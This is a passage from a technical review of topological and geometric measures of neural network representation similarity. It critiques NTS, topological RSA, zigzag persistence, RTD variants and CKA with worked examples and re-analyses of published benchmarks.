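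NTS also depends partly on sample size. Wang and Hu argue that it stays consistent across datasets of different sizes, and its range does stay fixed. But adding inputs makes the point cloud denser, so the tree edges become shorter and describe finer detail. If two networks form the same broad groups but differ by a little random noise at close range, a larger sample will contain more core pairs whose order depends on the noise, and the score will tend to fall. It is therefore safer to compare scores from samples of equal size.

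Because NTS uses ranks, multiplying all distances by a constant, or changing them in any other way that preserves their order, doesn't affect the score. Stretching a single neuron's activations can affect it. For their comparisons of language models, Wang and Hu first gave every neuron a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the scores were otherwise surprisingly low, especially for the Llama models. This step prevents a few neurons with large activations from determining the distances, but because it scales each neuron separately, rotating the original activations can change the score.

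In Wang and Hu's CIFAR-10 benchmark, NTS-E was faster than both SRTD-lite and RTD-lite. It needs only two trees, with no scaling and no matrix of minima or maxima. But ranks have no useful gradient, so NTS can't serve as a training loss in its current form.

### Flattening the smallest and largest distances

*Topological RSA* keeps all pairs of inputs but reduces the influence of their exact distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) developed it in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* for comparing brain regions as well as networks. They suspected that ordinary RSA uses too much detail, because differences between very small distances may be measurement noise and those between very large distances may matter little for what a brain or network does. Once it can tell two images apart perfectly, moving their representations further apart doesn't help it distinguish them.

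Their transform has a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u. For a distance d it gives

- 0 if d ≤ l,
- (d − l)/(u − l) if l < d < u,
- 1 if d ≥ u.

With l = 0 and u at the largest distance, the transform only rescales the distances, so the method is ordinary RSA. As l and u get closer to each other, the result approaches a binary matrix that records which inputs are neighbours. This matrix describes the same graph as a Vietoris-Rips complex at one threshold. Topological RSA therefore doesn't compute persistent homology or count clusters or loops.

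In their experiments, Lin and Kriegeskorte first replaced the distances with their ranks and set l and u as fractions of the ranked list, so every transformed matrix contains the same set of values. They then measured the Euclidean distance between two such matrices. In this case, Euclidean distance orders comparisons as a correlation would, so the result can be reported on a scale from −1 to 1.

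For the relabelled inputs, setting l = 1 and u = 4 on the raw distances turns every distance of 1 into 0 and the distances 4, 5 and 6 into 1. The correlation between the two matrices falls from −0.09 to −0.5. Both networks place a and d furthest apart, which raises the correlation in ordinary RSA. After the transform, that pair has the same value as any other pair of non-neighbours, and the networks' disagreement about neighbours has more effect on the correlation.

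A variant of the method measures distance along the neighbour graph. It joins two inputs by an edge if their distance is below u, uses the transformed distance as the edge's length, and finds the shortest path between each pair of inputs. If no path connects a pair, the distance between them is infinite.

Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate this variant with 40 points along a figure eight. In one version, the curve crosses itself and has two holes. In another, the strands sit slightly apart at the crossing, leaving one hole. They also bent both shapes out of the plane. Ordinary distance matrices mainly separated the flat shapes from the bent ones, while the graph distances mainly separated the shapes with a crossing from those without. The crossing is a shortcut, so separating the strands there lengthens the paths between many pairs of points, even though the points near it hardly move. Graph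 distances are also sensitive to the choice of inputs, because removing one input can remove a shortcut.

### Identifying brain regions and layers

To test whether the transform keeps the useful information, Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people who had looked at 62 images of faces, objects and places. The scans covered eight regions of the visual system. For each person, they averaged the other 23 people's transformed matrices for each region. They then tried to identify each of the remaining person's regions by finding the most similar average, where guessing would be right one time in eight.

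The best result came from l = 0.40 and u = 0.65. The 62 images form 1,891 pairs, and this setting sets about 1,420 of their distances to 0 or 1, leaving only about 470 with values in between. There is little reason to prefer these exact values, because many other settings did nearly as well and this one was the best of many tested on the same data.

As a group, settings with l close to u, which keep mostly neighbour relations, did not differ significantly from settings close to ordinary RSA (p = 0.434). Both groups did better than settings with two low thresholds, which only distinguish very close neighbours from everything else (p ≈ 0.005 for each). The lack of a significant difference between the first two groups suggests that much of the information that distinguishes these regions survives when most distances lose their exact values, though a result from 24 people doesn't prove that the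 methods are equally good.

The poor result for very close neighbours suggests that NTS and RTD-lite could also be sensitive to noise, because both rely on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects a point cloud. Most of these edges usually join close neighbours, where noise has the greatest effect on the order of distances. However, the tree also includes the longer edges between clusters, which a low threshold would leave out.

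The second test used ten copies of a nine-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Lin and Kriegeskorte presented the same 62 images and tried to identify each layer of one copy from the averages of the other nine. They also added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the distances. The settings close to ordinary RSA did better than those that emphasise neighbour relations at noise levels of 0.2 and above, but the two did not differ significantly at lower levels.

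This result goes against one of the original reasons for the method, which was that flattening small distances would protect the comparison from noise. This is probably because a hard threshold turns small errors into large ones. If a distance lies just below the threshold, a little noise can change its value from 0 to 1, while in ordinary RSA the same noise only shifts its rank slightly. Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological descriptions should not replace geometric ones in general. They recommend topological RSA mainly for theories that predict neighbour relations but not exact distances, such as the theory that a brain area represents the orientations of a striped pattern as a closed ring.

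### Following loops through a language model

NTS and topological RSA compare two representations without considering any layers between them. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) instead follow individual topological features from one layer of a language model to the next. They use *zigzag persistence*, a form of persistent homology for shapes that both gain and lose parts.

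Layers don't form the growing sequence that ordinary persistent homology requires, because two prompts can be neighbours in layer 5, move apart in layer 6 and come together again in layer 7. Zigzag persistence solves this by placing the intersection of every two adjacent layers between them:

K₁ ⊇ K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₂ ⊇ K₂ ∩ K₃ ⊆ K₃ …

Here Kᵢ is the complex for layer i. Each intersection is contained in the complexes on both sides, so we can trace a loop from one layer into the next through the part they share. The result is again a barcode, but a bar now starts and ends at a layer instead of a distance.

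Each point is the activation vector of a prompt's last token. At every layer, the method joins each point to its k nearest neighbours and fills in triangles and larger groups by the Vietoris-Rips rule. Using k instead of a distance threshold makes layers with large and small activations comparable, but the barcode covers only one scale at a time, and a different k can give different loops.

Suppose prompts a, b, c and d form an open ring in one layer. If all four edges remain in the next layer and no triangles fill the ring, the loop survives. The loop can also survive when the prompts that form it change. If the first layer also has a filled triangle cde, the ring through a, b, c and d is equivalent to one through a, b, c, e and d. The bar can then continue through the longer ring even if the next layer loses the edge cd.

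The barcode gives two quantities. *Births' relative frequency* measures the rate at which new features appear at each layer. *Inter-layer persistence* measures how long features survive across layers and serves as the similarity score, with the main focus on loops (H1). We can think of it as the share of one layer's loops that survive to another layer. If layer 10 has 40 loops and 30 survive to layer 15, the share is 0.75. If layer 15 has 60 loops, the same 30 make up only half of them, so the share depends on which layer we start from.

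The score also depends on the layers in between. If a loop disappears in layer 12 and an identical one appears in layer 13, the barcode has two separate bars. Two layers with the same neighbour graph could therefore share no surviving loops, whereas CKA, NTS and topological RSA would not be affected by the intervening layers. This dependence is useful for studying how a model transforms its inputs step by step, but it makes inter-layer persistence unsuitable as a general measure of how similar two layers are.

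*Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up using sentences from movie reviews, found three phases across the layers of Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4. Neighbour relations changed rapidly in the early layers, were stable in the middle and changed again shortly before the output. The 2024 paper had divided the layers into four phases, so the broad pattern is better supported than the exact boundaries.

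Both papers also tested whether high persistence identifies layers that a model does not need. If most loops survive a block of layers, those layers change the neighbour relations little, so removing them should do little damage. In the earlier work, pruning layers this way performed comparably to the best existing pruning methods. In the follow-up, removing contiguous layers from regions of high persistence preserved models' performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. OSS-20B was more sensitive to pruning but showed the same trend.

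These experiments link a topological score to behaviour, which few tests of similarity measures do. But the results only matched those of existing methods, so they don't show that loops contain information about redundant layers that simpler measures miss.

### Comparing the scores

All these scores require the same inputs in every representation, but they use different parts of the neighbour structure.

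| Score | Range | What leaves it unchanged | Homology used |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTS-E and NTS-M | −1 to 1 | any change that keeps all distances in the same order | H0 |
| Topological RSA, on ranked distances | −1 to 1 as a correlation | any change that keeps all distances in the same order | none |
| Inter-layer persistence, as a share of loops | 0 to 1 | any change that keeps each input's k nearest neighbours | mainly H1 |

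Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling the activations does not change any of these scores when they use Euclidean distances without further preprocessing. A general linear map can change all of them, because it can change which inputs are neighbours.

A fixed range doesn't make values from different scores comparable. If we randomly shuffle the inputs of one network, the correlation in topological RSA averages 0 over all possible orders, while NTS tends to be negative. A share of surviving loops can't fall below 0. An NTS of 0.3 may therefore be further above chance than a topological RSA correlation of 0.3. Recomputing a score after many random shuffles shows what value to expect by chance for the networks being compared.

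## Which differences between point clouds do CKA and CCA miss?

Real layers have no known true similarity score, so a disagreement between CKA and a topological measure doesn't show which is wrong. Artificial point clouds avoid this problem because whoever builds them knows what changed. Barannikov and colleagues built two such tests for RTD, one with clusters and one with rings, and added a third that uses flat maps of real images. Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated all three with RTD-lite, and Wang and Hu repeated the cluster and map tests with their own measures.

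### Splitting a cloud into clusters and rings

The clusters test starts with 300 points drawn from a normal distribution in the plane. Barannikov and colleagues split them into 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 or 12 groups and moved the groups to evenly spaced positions on a circle of radius 10. They then compared each split cloud with the original. The difference should grow with the number of groups.

The rings test starts with 500 points on a circle of radius 1 and moves them onto one to five concentric circles with radii between 0.5 and 1.5. Each cloud is compared with the five-ring cloud, so the difference should shrink as the number of rings approaches five.

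Each measure receives a Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of settings it puts in the expected order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Tulchinskii and colleagues later added RTD-lite to the original results.

| Measure | Clusters | Rings |
|---|---|---|
| RTD | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| RTD-lite | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| IMD | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| Linear CKA | 0.23 | −0.2 |
| SVCCA | 0.14 | −0.2 |

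The seven cluster settings form only 21 pairs. CKA's score of 0.23 means that 13 pairs are in the expected order and 8 are in the wrong one. A random ordering scores at least that high 28 per cent of the time, and at least as high as IMD's 0.43 about 12 per cent of the time. Only one of the 5,040 possible orderings gives RTD's score of 1.0, so luck is a poor explanation for that result.

The rings test is weaker because one of its five settings compares five rings with five rings. If both clouds are the same, any sensible measure ranks that comparison as the most similar, which decides four of the ten pairs in advance. A random order of the other four clouds would then reach 0.8 or more one time in six. IMD also equals RTD here without using which points correspond between the clouds, so the test gives little evidence about the value of a paired comparison.

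### Why linear CKA can't count groups

Linear CKA is ‖C_XY‖² / ( ‖C_X‖ · ‖C_Y‖ ), where C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the two clouds and C_XY is the cross-covariance matrix between them. CCA and Procrustes use the same three matrices in different formulas, so none of these measures can detect a change to the clouds that preserves all three matrices.

Three or more equally spaced groups on a circle have the same covariance however many there are. Let θ_g be the angle of group g, and let k be the number of groups. Along a direction φ, the variance of the group centres is

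(1/k) Σ 100 cos²(θ_g − φ) = 50 + (50/k) Σ cos(2θ_g − 2φ).

The last sum is zero for every k ≥ 3 because the doubled angles are also evenly spaced around the circle, so their cosines cancel. The centres therefore have a variance of 50 in every direction. If the original cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the variance within each group adds 1, so C_Y has 51 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

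The covariance between the clouds depends on which points go into which group, and the RTD paper does not say how the points were assigned. Suppose the assignment was random. Each point in the split cloud is then its original position plus a shift that has nothing to do with that position. The shift contributes nothing to C_XY on average, so C_XY equals C_X, with 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives

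CKA = 2 / ( √2 · 51√2 ) = 1/51 ≈ 0.02.

For a circle of radius R, CKA is 1/(1 + R²/2), so it depends on how far the groups moved but not on how many there are. The exception is two groups, which spread the cloud along only one line and give a CKA of about 0.014.

With 300 points, chance produces some correlation between the shifts and the original positions. This raises the average CKA for three or more groups to about 0.026, with a standard deviation of about 0.012, so CKA's ranking of those clouds is almost entirely sampling noise. Tulchinskii and colleagues report that CKA changes chaotically on this test, while Wang and Hu call it largely insensitive. Both descriptions are consistent with small random fluctuations around a constant value.

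If Barannikov and colleagues had instead grouped points by position, CKA would have risen steadily with the number of groups. Cutting the original cloud into equal wedges and moving each wedge outwards would give a CKA of about 0.49 with two groups, 0.62 with three and 0.82 with twelve. Its Kendall correlation would then be close to −1 instead of 0.23. The erratic result they obtained is therefore indirect evidence that they assigned points to groups at random.

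The same argument applies to CCA. With random assignment and at least three groups, both canonical correlations are about 1/√51, or 0.14, regardless of the number of groups. Two groups are again an exception because their shift affects only one direction. The other direction still correlates perfectly with the original, so the mean CCA correlation is about 0.55. The direction of the shift holds 99.02 per cent of the variance, so under the usual 99 per cent rule, a little sampling noise determines whether SVCCA keeps the other direction.

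For the rings, suppose each point keeps its angle and only its radius changes, independently of the angle. If r and s are a point's radii in the two clouds, then

CKA = (mean of r·s)² / ( mean of r² · mean of s² ).

CKA between a single ring of radius 1 and five rings at radii 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 is 0.89. It is still 0.89 if we replace the five rings with an unbroken band whose radii are spread evenly from 0.39 to 1.61. CKA depends on how much the radii vary, but not on the gaps between the rings. Both canonical correlations equal the square root of CKA here, so CCA ranks the clouds in the same order. This probably explains why CKA and SVCCA both scored −0.2.

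### Would a nonlinear kernel help?

Barannikov and colleagues also tried CKA with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, whose width determines how fast similarity decays with distance. Three widths gave Kendall correlations of 0.23, 0.04 and 0.14 on the clusters test, no better than linear CKA.

A kernel can in principle make CKA sensitive to the number of groups. With a fixed width of 1, equal to the spread of a single group, the expected CKA falls steadily from about 0.48 with two groups to 0.16 with twelve if points are assigned to groups at random. At that width, the kernel gives weight mainly to each point's near neighbours, and a random split into k groups separates the point from all but one in k of them.

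A wide kernel loses this information. Researchers often set the width to a fraction of the median distance in each cloud, and with three or more groups the median distance lies between groups. At that width, all the points in a group look almost identical, so only their group membership matters. With random assignment, membership is unrelated to a point's original position. The published failure may therefore come from the choice of width, so it doesn't show that kernel methods can't detect clusters.

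RSA does not solve the problem either. When Wang and Hu reran the clusters test with RSA on the full distance matrices, it behaved much like CKA. RSA correlates the distances between all pairs of points, and most of those pairs are far apart.

### Two ways to miss a cluster

CKA falls from 1 for identical clouds to about 0.02 as soon as the groups separate. But it can't distinguish two groups from twelve, because it is already close to its minimum with two.

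CKA can also miss clusters when it is close to 1, and this case may matter more for comparing networks. Suppose a layer with one neuron gives 100 inputs the activations 1 to 100. A second network replaces each group of ten consecutive activations with their mean, which produces ten separate clusters. CKA between the two is 0.99 because the activations move very little compared with their full range. On raw distances, the two spanning trees have lengths 99 and 90, and the spanning tree of their union has length 9. RTD-lite is therefore 90 in one direction and 81 in the other, about nine tenths of the maximum possible for these trees.

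So CKA is high if clusters form without disturbing the broad layout and low if their formation scrambles it. The number of clusters hardly affects CKA in either case. In the earlier example, four evenly spaced inputs separate into two pairs without disturbing the broad layout, and CKA is 0.93.

### Why does RTD-lite fall?

RTD-lite ranks the seven cluster settings in exactly the reverse order. It rates the cloud with twelve groups as the most similar to the original and the one with two groups as the least similar. Tulchinskii and colleagues interpret this as a sign that groups on the circle tend to form a single cluster again. They compare the measures by the absolute value of the Kendall correlation and conclude that RTD-lite captures the change correctly. But a measure of difference that shrinks as the difference grows would mislead anyone using it to decide which of two networks is closer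 to a third.

Their interpretation has some basis. With two groups, the centres are 20 apart, while with twelve, neighbouring centres are only 5.2 apart, and the outermost points of neighbouring groups come close to each other. The formula for RTD-lite suggests a different main cause, though. If w is the scaled distance matrix of the original cloud and w′ that of the split cloud, the average over both directions is

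½ T(w) + ½ T(w′) − T(min(w, w′)).

T(w) is the same in every comparison, so the fall in the score must come from the other two terms. When 300 points form more groups, each group has fewer points spread over the same area. The points in a group are then further apart, and the total length of the trees inside the groups grows roughly with the square root of the number of groups. By a standard estimate for random points, this total after scaling is about 3.7 for two groups and 9.4 for twelve. Most of this length appears in both T(w′) and T(min(w, w′)). The formula adds half of the first term and subtracts all of the second, so the growth lowers the score by up to about 3.

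The gaps between groups contribute less to T(w′). Two groups have one long gap between them and twelve groups have eleven short ones, but after scaling, the gaps add a total of only about 1 to T(w′) in either case.

This estimate implies that the two directions of RTD-lite differ by about 14 with two groups and 8 with twelve, which is close to the 13.1 and 7.7 that Wang and Hu measured for the full RTD. RTD-lite therefore more likely falls because a fixed number of points is spread over more groups than because the groups are merging.

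Wang and Hu call the trend anomalous and note that SRTD-lite, which also uses the maximum of the two distance matrices, rises as expected. They conclude that the maximum is essential for a robust divergence. Using the maximum does correct the trend in this test. It keeps distances within a group at the scale of the original cloud, where they are about seven times longer than in the split cloud. The thinning of the groups that lowers RTD-lite therefore raises SRTD-lite. Wang and Hu's percentages for the full SRTD imply that it grows by a factor of about 2.6 from two groups to twelve, and thinning alone would give a factor of about 2.4.

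Calling the maximum "essential" is an overstatement, however, because full RTD orders all seven settings correctly without it. Since RTD rises while RTD-lite falls, the loop bars must grow by more than the cluster bars shrink. RTD's perfect score on the *clusters* test therefore comes from loops. Each loop is a ring in the union of the two neighbour graphs, combining edges within groups from the split cloud with edges between groups from the original.

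### Maps of handwritten digits

The third test uses real data, a collection of handwritten digits called MNIST. UMAP is an algorithm that draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, keeping each point near its neighbours where possible. When set to consider few neighbours, it produces crisp, separate clusters, while with many it gives more weight to the overall layout and the clusters often overlap. Barannikov and colleagues mapped MNIST with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 neighbours and compared every pair of maps.

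RTD increased smoothly as the settings moved apart, but CKA showed no regular pattern. Tulchinskii and colleagues found the same smooth increase with RTD-lite, which changed in the expected direction, unlike in the clusters test. Wang and Hu repeated the experiment with NTS and SRTD-lite, which also changed smoothly, while RSA again behaved like CKA.

This test shows that the topological measures track UMAP's neighbour setting, but it is weaker evidence that CKA is wrong. UMAP is much better at keeping neighbours together than at preserving the distances between faraway clusters, so its placement of the ten digit clusters can vary. If the cluster of sevens moves from one side of the map to the other, linear CKA changes a great deal, as it should, because the layout has changed. A measure should respond smoothly to the neighbour setting only if the layout also changes smoothly. Comparing several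 maps made with the same setting but different random starts would show how much of CKA's variation comes from such rearrangements.

### Is a cloud with more groups really less similar?

The clusters test relies on the assumption that twelve groups differ more from one cloud than two groups do. This is reasonable if points are assigned to groups at random. With k groups, two close neighbours in the original cloud then have a 1 in k chance of landing in the same group, so the share of neighbours that stay together falls from a half with two groups to a twelfth with twelve. If the aim is to measure whether neighbours stay together, RTD ranks the clouds in the right order.

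CKA's nearly constant score of 0.02 is correct as a measure of broad layout. A random split into two groups already destroys almost all of the original layout, and ten more groups can't destroy much more. The test therefore shows that RTD and CKA measure different properties. It would show that CKA is the worse measure only if the agreed aim were to preserve neighbours.

The choice of tests also favours the topological measures. The RTD paper introduced the tests to show what RTD can do, it shares three authors with the RTD-lite paper, and Wang and Hu used the clusters and UMAP tests to support measures of their own. The three tests change the number of clusters, the number of rings or the neighbour structure of a map, the features these measures were built to detect. Supporters of CKA might have chosen tests that move clusters around while keeping the nearest neighbours fixed.

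### Changes that CKA sees and merge scores do not

Wang and Hu explain NTS with one such case, a pair of clouds with a CKA of about 0.68 and an NTS of 1. The gap between the two scores can be larger, and it also affects RTD. Suppose a one-neuron layer places the inputs a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one network and at 0, 1, 3 and −4 in another. Only d has moved, to the opposite side of the other three.

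| Measure, on raw distances | Value |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.43 |
| NTS-M | 1 |
| NTS-E | 0.8 |
| RTD, each direction | 0 |
| RTD-lite, each direction | 0 |
| SRTD-lite | 2 |

In both networks, a and b merge at threshold 1, c joins them at 2 and d joins at 4. The union of the two neighbour graphs has the same merges and no open loop, so RTD has nothing to count. (With the standard scaling, RTD-lite would be slightly positive, about 0.05 on average, because the 0.9 quantiles differ.) But d's neighbours, from nearest to furthest, are c, b and a in the first network and a, b and c in the second. A search for the image most similar to d would therefore return c in the first network and a in the second.

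Two clusters merge at the distance between their nearest points, so the positions of their other points don't affect the merge threshold. CKA depends on the position of d relative to all the other points, and it correctly shows a large change here.

SRTD-lite also detects the move, because it counts two inputs as close only if they are close in both networks. No input is within 4 of d in both networks. Input b is the first to meet this condition, at threshold 6, and the delay from 4 to 6 produces the score of 2. This example supports including the maximum better than the clusters test does, since the difference detected here doesn't depend on how densely the points fill each group.

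Bending a cloud can have a similar effect. Linear CKA between the ten inputs along a line and the same ten around a ring is only about 0.45, so it detects the change, as does full RTD. RTD-lite, the faster version that counts only clusters, can't distinguish the two clouds.

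## Do the measures agree on layers, training stages and models?

Researchers test topological measures on trained networks by checking the results against an observation or expectation, such as how often two networks give different answers or which layers should correspond. In these experiments, CKA and the topological measures mostly agree on large differences but disagree on smaller ones. Which measure does better depends on what it is meant to predict.

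### Predicting disagreement and predicting errors

In 2022, Barannikov and colleagues tested RTD on two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20. They compared each network at different stages of training and measured *prediction disagreement*, the share of images to which two models assign different labels. They correlated this disagreement with RTD and with 1 − CKA, which also grows as representations become less similar.

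| Network | Correlation of RTD with disagreement | Correlation of 1 − CKA with disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 0.976 | 0.818 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.971 | 0.924 |

High correlations are easy to obtain during training because most quantities change steadily in one direction. Suppose a network's disagreement with its finished version falls by a fifth from each checkpoint to the next, over ten checkpoints. The number of remaining checkpoints then correlates with the disagreement at 0.96, although it contains no information about activations. The gap between the correlations for RTD and CKA is therefore more informative than the size of either one.

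Part of this gap may arise because the two scores grow at different rates. If a small change in the activations doubles, RTD roughly doubles, because its bars are differences between distances. 1 − CKA roughly quadruples, because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two similarity matrices, and 1 minus the cosine of a small angle grows with the square of the angle. Suppose a one-neuron layer gives three inputs the activations 0, 1 and 3, and another checkpoint moves the third input to 3.1. On raw distances, the averaged RTD is 0.05, and 1 − CKA is 0.00014. If the third input moves to 3.2 instead, RTD rises to 0.10 and 1 − CKA to 0.00053.

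This curvature lowers an ordinary linear correlation. If disagreement grows in proportion to the change in the activations and the score grows with the square of that change, the correlation between them is about 0.97 for evenly spaced disagreements. It is about 0.89 for an exponential distribution, in which most disagreements are small. Curvature alone could therefore explain ResNet-20's 0.924, which lies between these values, but VGG-11's 0.818 is too low for that. A rank correlation would show how much curvature matters, because squaring positive values doesn't change their order.

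The result reverses when the target is the error rate. In their appendix, Barannikov and colleagues tested eight kinds of shift in the image data, and 1 − CKA correlated better with the error rate than RTD did in seven of them. It also did better on both datasets in their transfer-learning test, in which a network trained for one task learns another. If the measures were equally good and the ten comparisons independent, CKA would do better in nine or more of them only about 1 per cent of the time. The comparisons probably aren't fully independent, but nine out of ten is hard to dismiss as luck.

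Disagreement compares two sets of predictions with each other, while the error rate compares one set with the true labels. Two networks that each mislabel 10 per cent of images can disagree on no images, if they make the same mistakes, or on 20 per cent, if they never mislabel the same image. When the same network labels normal and altered images, the two quantities are closer but still not equal. Suppose the network mislabels 10 of 100 normal images, and the alteration changes 30 of its predictions: 25 from right to wrong, 2 from wrong to right and 3 from one wrong label to another. Disagreement is then 30 per cent, and the error rate on the altered images is 33 per cent.

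In these experiments, RTD was better for predicting whether two checkpoints will give the same answers, and CKA was better for estimating how much a shift in the data will harm accuracy. Anyone who can run both networks can count their disagreements directly without either measure, so the correlations are useful here as a check on the measures.

Barannikov and colleagues also applied RTD to ensembles, groups of networks that combine their predictions. Combining predictions can correct a mistake only if some networks in the group predict something different, so disagreement is a natural target for ensembles. But disagreement alone is not enough, because a network that guesses at random doesn't improve the ensemble even though its predictions differ from the others'.

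### Graph networks in training and under attack

Tulchinskii and colleagues made a similar comparison on graph neural networks, which label a graph's nodes by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The networks classified products in a graph of Amazon purchases, with test accuracies between 87 and 91 per cent. The team compared each layer during training with its final state, and RTD-lite generally fell as training went on, apart from a few early rises.

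They then attacked the graphs by changing 5 to 25 per cent of their connections, either after training (an *evasion* attack) or before it (a *poisoning* attack). They tested a standard network and three designed to resist attacks, and compared each network's representations before and after the attack. CKA, RTD, RTD-lite and a fourth measure, normalized space alignment, all generally followed the rate of misclassified nodes, so the topological measures and CKA generally agree on this task.

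The exception was GCN-SVD under evasion attacks, where all the measures departed from the misclassification rate. This network defends itself by keeping only a simplified, low-rank version of the graph. Tulchinskii and colleagues, following earlier work by Ebadulla and Singh, interpret the departure as a sign of a weakness that the error rate doesn't show. That may be right, but it needs independent evidence. If a match with the error rate counts in a measure's favour and a mismatch counts as a hidden weakness in the network, no result could count against the measure. A stronger attack that broke GCN-SVD more easily than its error rate suggested would be good evidence.

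### Which layers correspond?

When two networks differ only in their random starting weights, layer 5 in one should resemble layer 5 in the other more than it resembles the other's layer 4 or 6. Kornblith and colleagues used this expectation to test CKA. Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated the test with ten copies of All-CNN, a network made only of convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. For each layer of one copy, they chose the layer of another copy with the best score as the predicted match.

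RTD and RTD-lite identified the corresponding layer 98 per cent of the time and CKA 96 per cent, which leaves little room for any measure to stand out. The two-point difference comes from comparisons among the same ten networks, and the paper gives no margin of error. On the four graph architectures, RTD-lite also gave corresponding layers the lowest scores.

Barannikov and colleagues compared all pairs of layers within a network and found that RTD and CKA produce broadly similar patterns for VGG-11 and ResNet-20. For the deeper ResNet-50, they say RTD better shows the blocks, which are runs of consecutive layers that resemble one another more than they resemble the rest of the network. But a clearer block pattern is not necessarily more accurate. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025), which proposes its own kernel measure, notes that the blocks in CKA scores come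 mainly from a few dominant data points.

RTD and CKA could show different blocks in ResNet-50 if some inputs have much larger activations than the rest, because the two measures weight such inputs differently. Suppose two one-neuron layers give 99 inputs activations that are unrelated between the layers, with a standard deviation of 1, and both give one further input an activation of 100. CKA is then about 0.98, although the layers agree on only that one input. In RTD, that input merges with the others last in both layers and adds little to the total, so the score comes mainly from the other 99. To test this explanation, one could remove the dominant inputs, recompute both scores and check whether the blocks remain.

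Wang and Hu found a much clearer conflict. They trained ten small eight-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, all to above 89 per cent accuracy, and compared every layer of each network with every layer of the others. Averaged over the 45 pairs of networks, CKA, RSA and NTS were highest for layers at the same or a neighbouring depth and fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. RTD, RTD-lite and SRTD-lite were irregular and could, for example, place layer 8 closer to layer 1 than to layer 4.

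This is compatible with the good results on All-CNN. Matching layers only requires the corresponding layer to score best, while Wang and Hu also looked at the order of the other layers. RTD-lite could match every layer correctly and still rank distant layers in a strange order.

Wang and Hu blame the lack of normalisation and the division by the 0.9 quantile. The tree formulas support them. The tree of max(w, w′) is at least as long as either network's own tree, and the tree of min(w, w′) is at most as long as either. Therefore

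SRTD-lite(w, w′) ≥ |T(w) − T(w′)|,

so two layers with scaled trees of different lengths can't be close, even if they merge the inputs in exactly the same order. If the trees of layers 1, 4 and 8 had lengths of 1,500, 2,500 and 1,600, layer 4 would be at least 900 away from layer 8, while layer 1 could be as close as 100. These lengths are invented, but anyone with the networks could calculate the real ones and see whether they explain the inversions.

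The idea that similarity should fall smoothly with depth is also an assumption. It is reasonable for a plain chain of convolutional layers but fails for networks with skip connections, where Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in which a layer can resemble a more distant layer more than its neighbour. Still, when CKA, RSA and NTS agree and only the unnormalised scores differ, scaling is the likelier explanation.

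### The break at the final pooling layer

In the same small networks, NTS and the RTD-type scores show a sharp drop in similarity at the final pooling layer, while CKA and RSA do not. Wang and Hu call this drop a functional shift that geometric measures miss. The pooling layer follows the eighth convolutional layer and averages each feature over all positions in the image. Assuming standard padding in the earlier layers, it reduces a 6-by-6 grid of 64 features, or 2,304 numbers, to 64.

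We can write out what this does to the distances. For two images, let D be the distance between their activations before pooling and P the distance after it. Then

D² = 36 P² + S,

where S adds up how much the difference between the two images varies from position to position. Pooling removes S. If P is large for images of different classes and small for images of the same class, then S has little effect on distances between classes but can dominate distances within a class. Pooling then changes which images of a class are neighbours, while the broad layout stays the same.

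Suppose a layer records one feature at two positions. Three cat images give (30, 30), (32, 27) and (31, 31), and three truck images give (10, 10), (8, 13) and (9, 9). Average pooling reduces these to 30, 29.5 and 31 for the cats and 10, 10.5 and 9 for the trucks. The first cat's nearest neighbour is the third cat before pooling and the second cat afterwards. Linear CKA between the two layers is above 0.999 and RSA with rank correlation is 0.97, but both versions of NTS are only 0.11. The scores differ in the same way as in Wang and Hu's experiment, even though the cats and trucks remain perfectly separate.

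This explains how a break could appear in NTS alone, but not why it would matter for the network's function. Wang and Hu report no experiment that connects the break to accuracy or any other behaviour, and the architecture gives a reason to doubt the connection. Pooling is a fixed average followed by a linear classifier, so the class scores are already linear functions of the eighth layer's output, and the position information that pooling discards does not affect those scores. CKA's high score is therefore the better guide to which labels the network can assign. When the activations are used to search for similar images, though, the change in neighbours is real and NTS should reflect it.

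A simple control would be to average the activations after an earlier layer where the network does no pooling, such as the fifth, and compare them with that layer's unpooled activations. If NTS drops just as sharply, the break reflects averaging itself and not a special transition at the end of the network. Another test would be to check whether the size of the break across the ten networks predicts their accuracy or their disagreement on altered images. If it did, that would give some support to calling the break functional.

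### NTS and CKA on language models

In 2025, *SRTD* noted that researchers had explored RTD much less than CKA on language models. Wang and Hu later compared 17 language models, including several from the Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Llama families. They followed REEF, a 2024 procedure for detecting whether one model derives from another. At every layer, they recorded the last token's activation vector for 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech.

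The first comparison was between the layers within each model, with the scores drawn as a heat map. With NTS, models from the same family had similar maps on both datasets. With CKA, this was true only for InternLM. Nearly all the CKA scores for Llama were close to the maximum, and the CKA maps for Qwen and Baichuan changed after fine-tuning.

Wang and Hu take the resemblance within model families as evidence for NTS, since models with a common origin should keep much of their structure. But fine-tuning may have changed how Qwen's layers relate to one another, in which case the differing CKA maps would be correct. They also compare the maps only by eye, without measuring how alike two of them are. Similar patterns may not be specific to a family either, since Gardinazzi and colleagues, who followed loops through the layers, found consistent behaviour across different language models.

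Wang and Hu compared the models with one another at layer 6 on TruthfulQA. Most pairs without a Llama model had a CKA above 0.8, so families such as Qwen, Mistral and InternLM are hard to tell apart by CKA. NTS scores covered a wider range.

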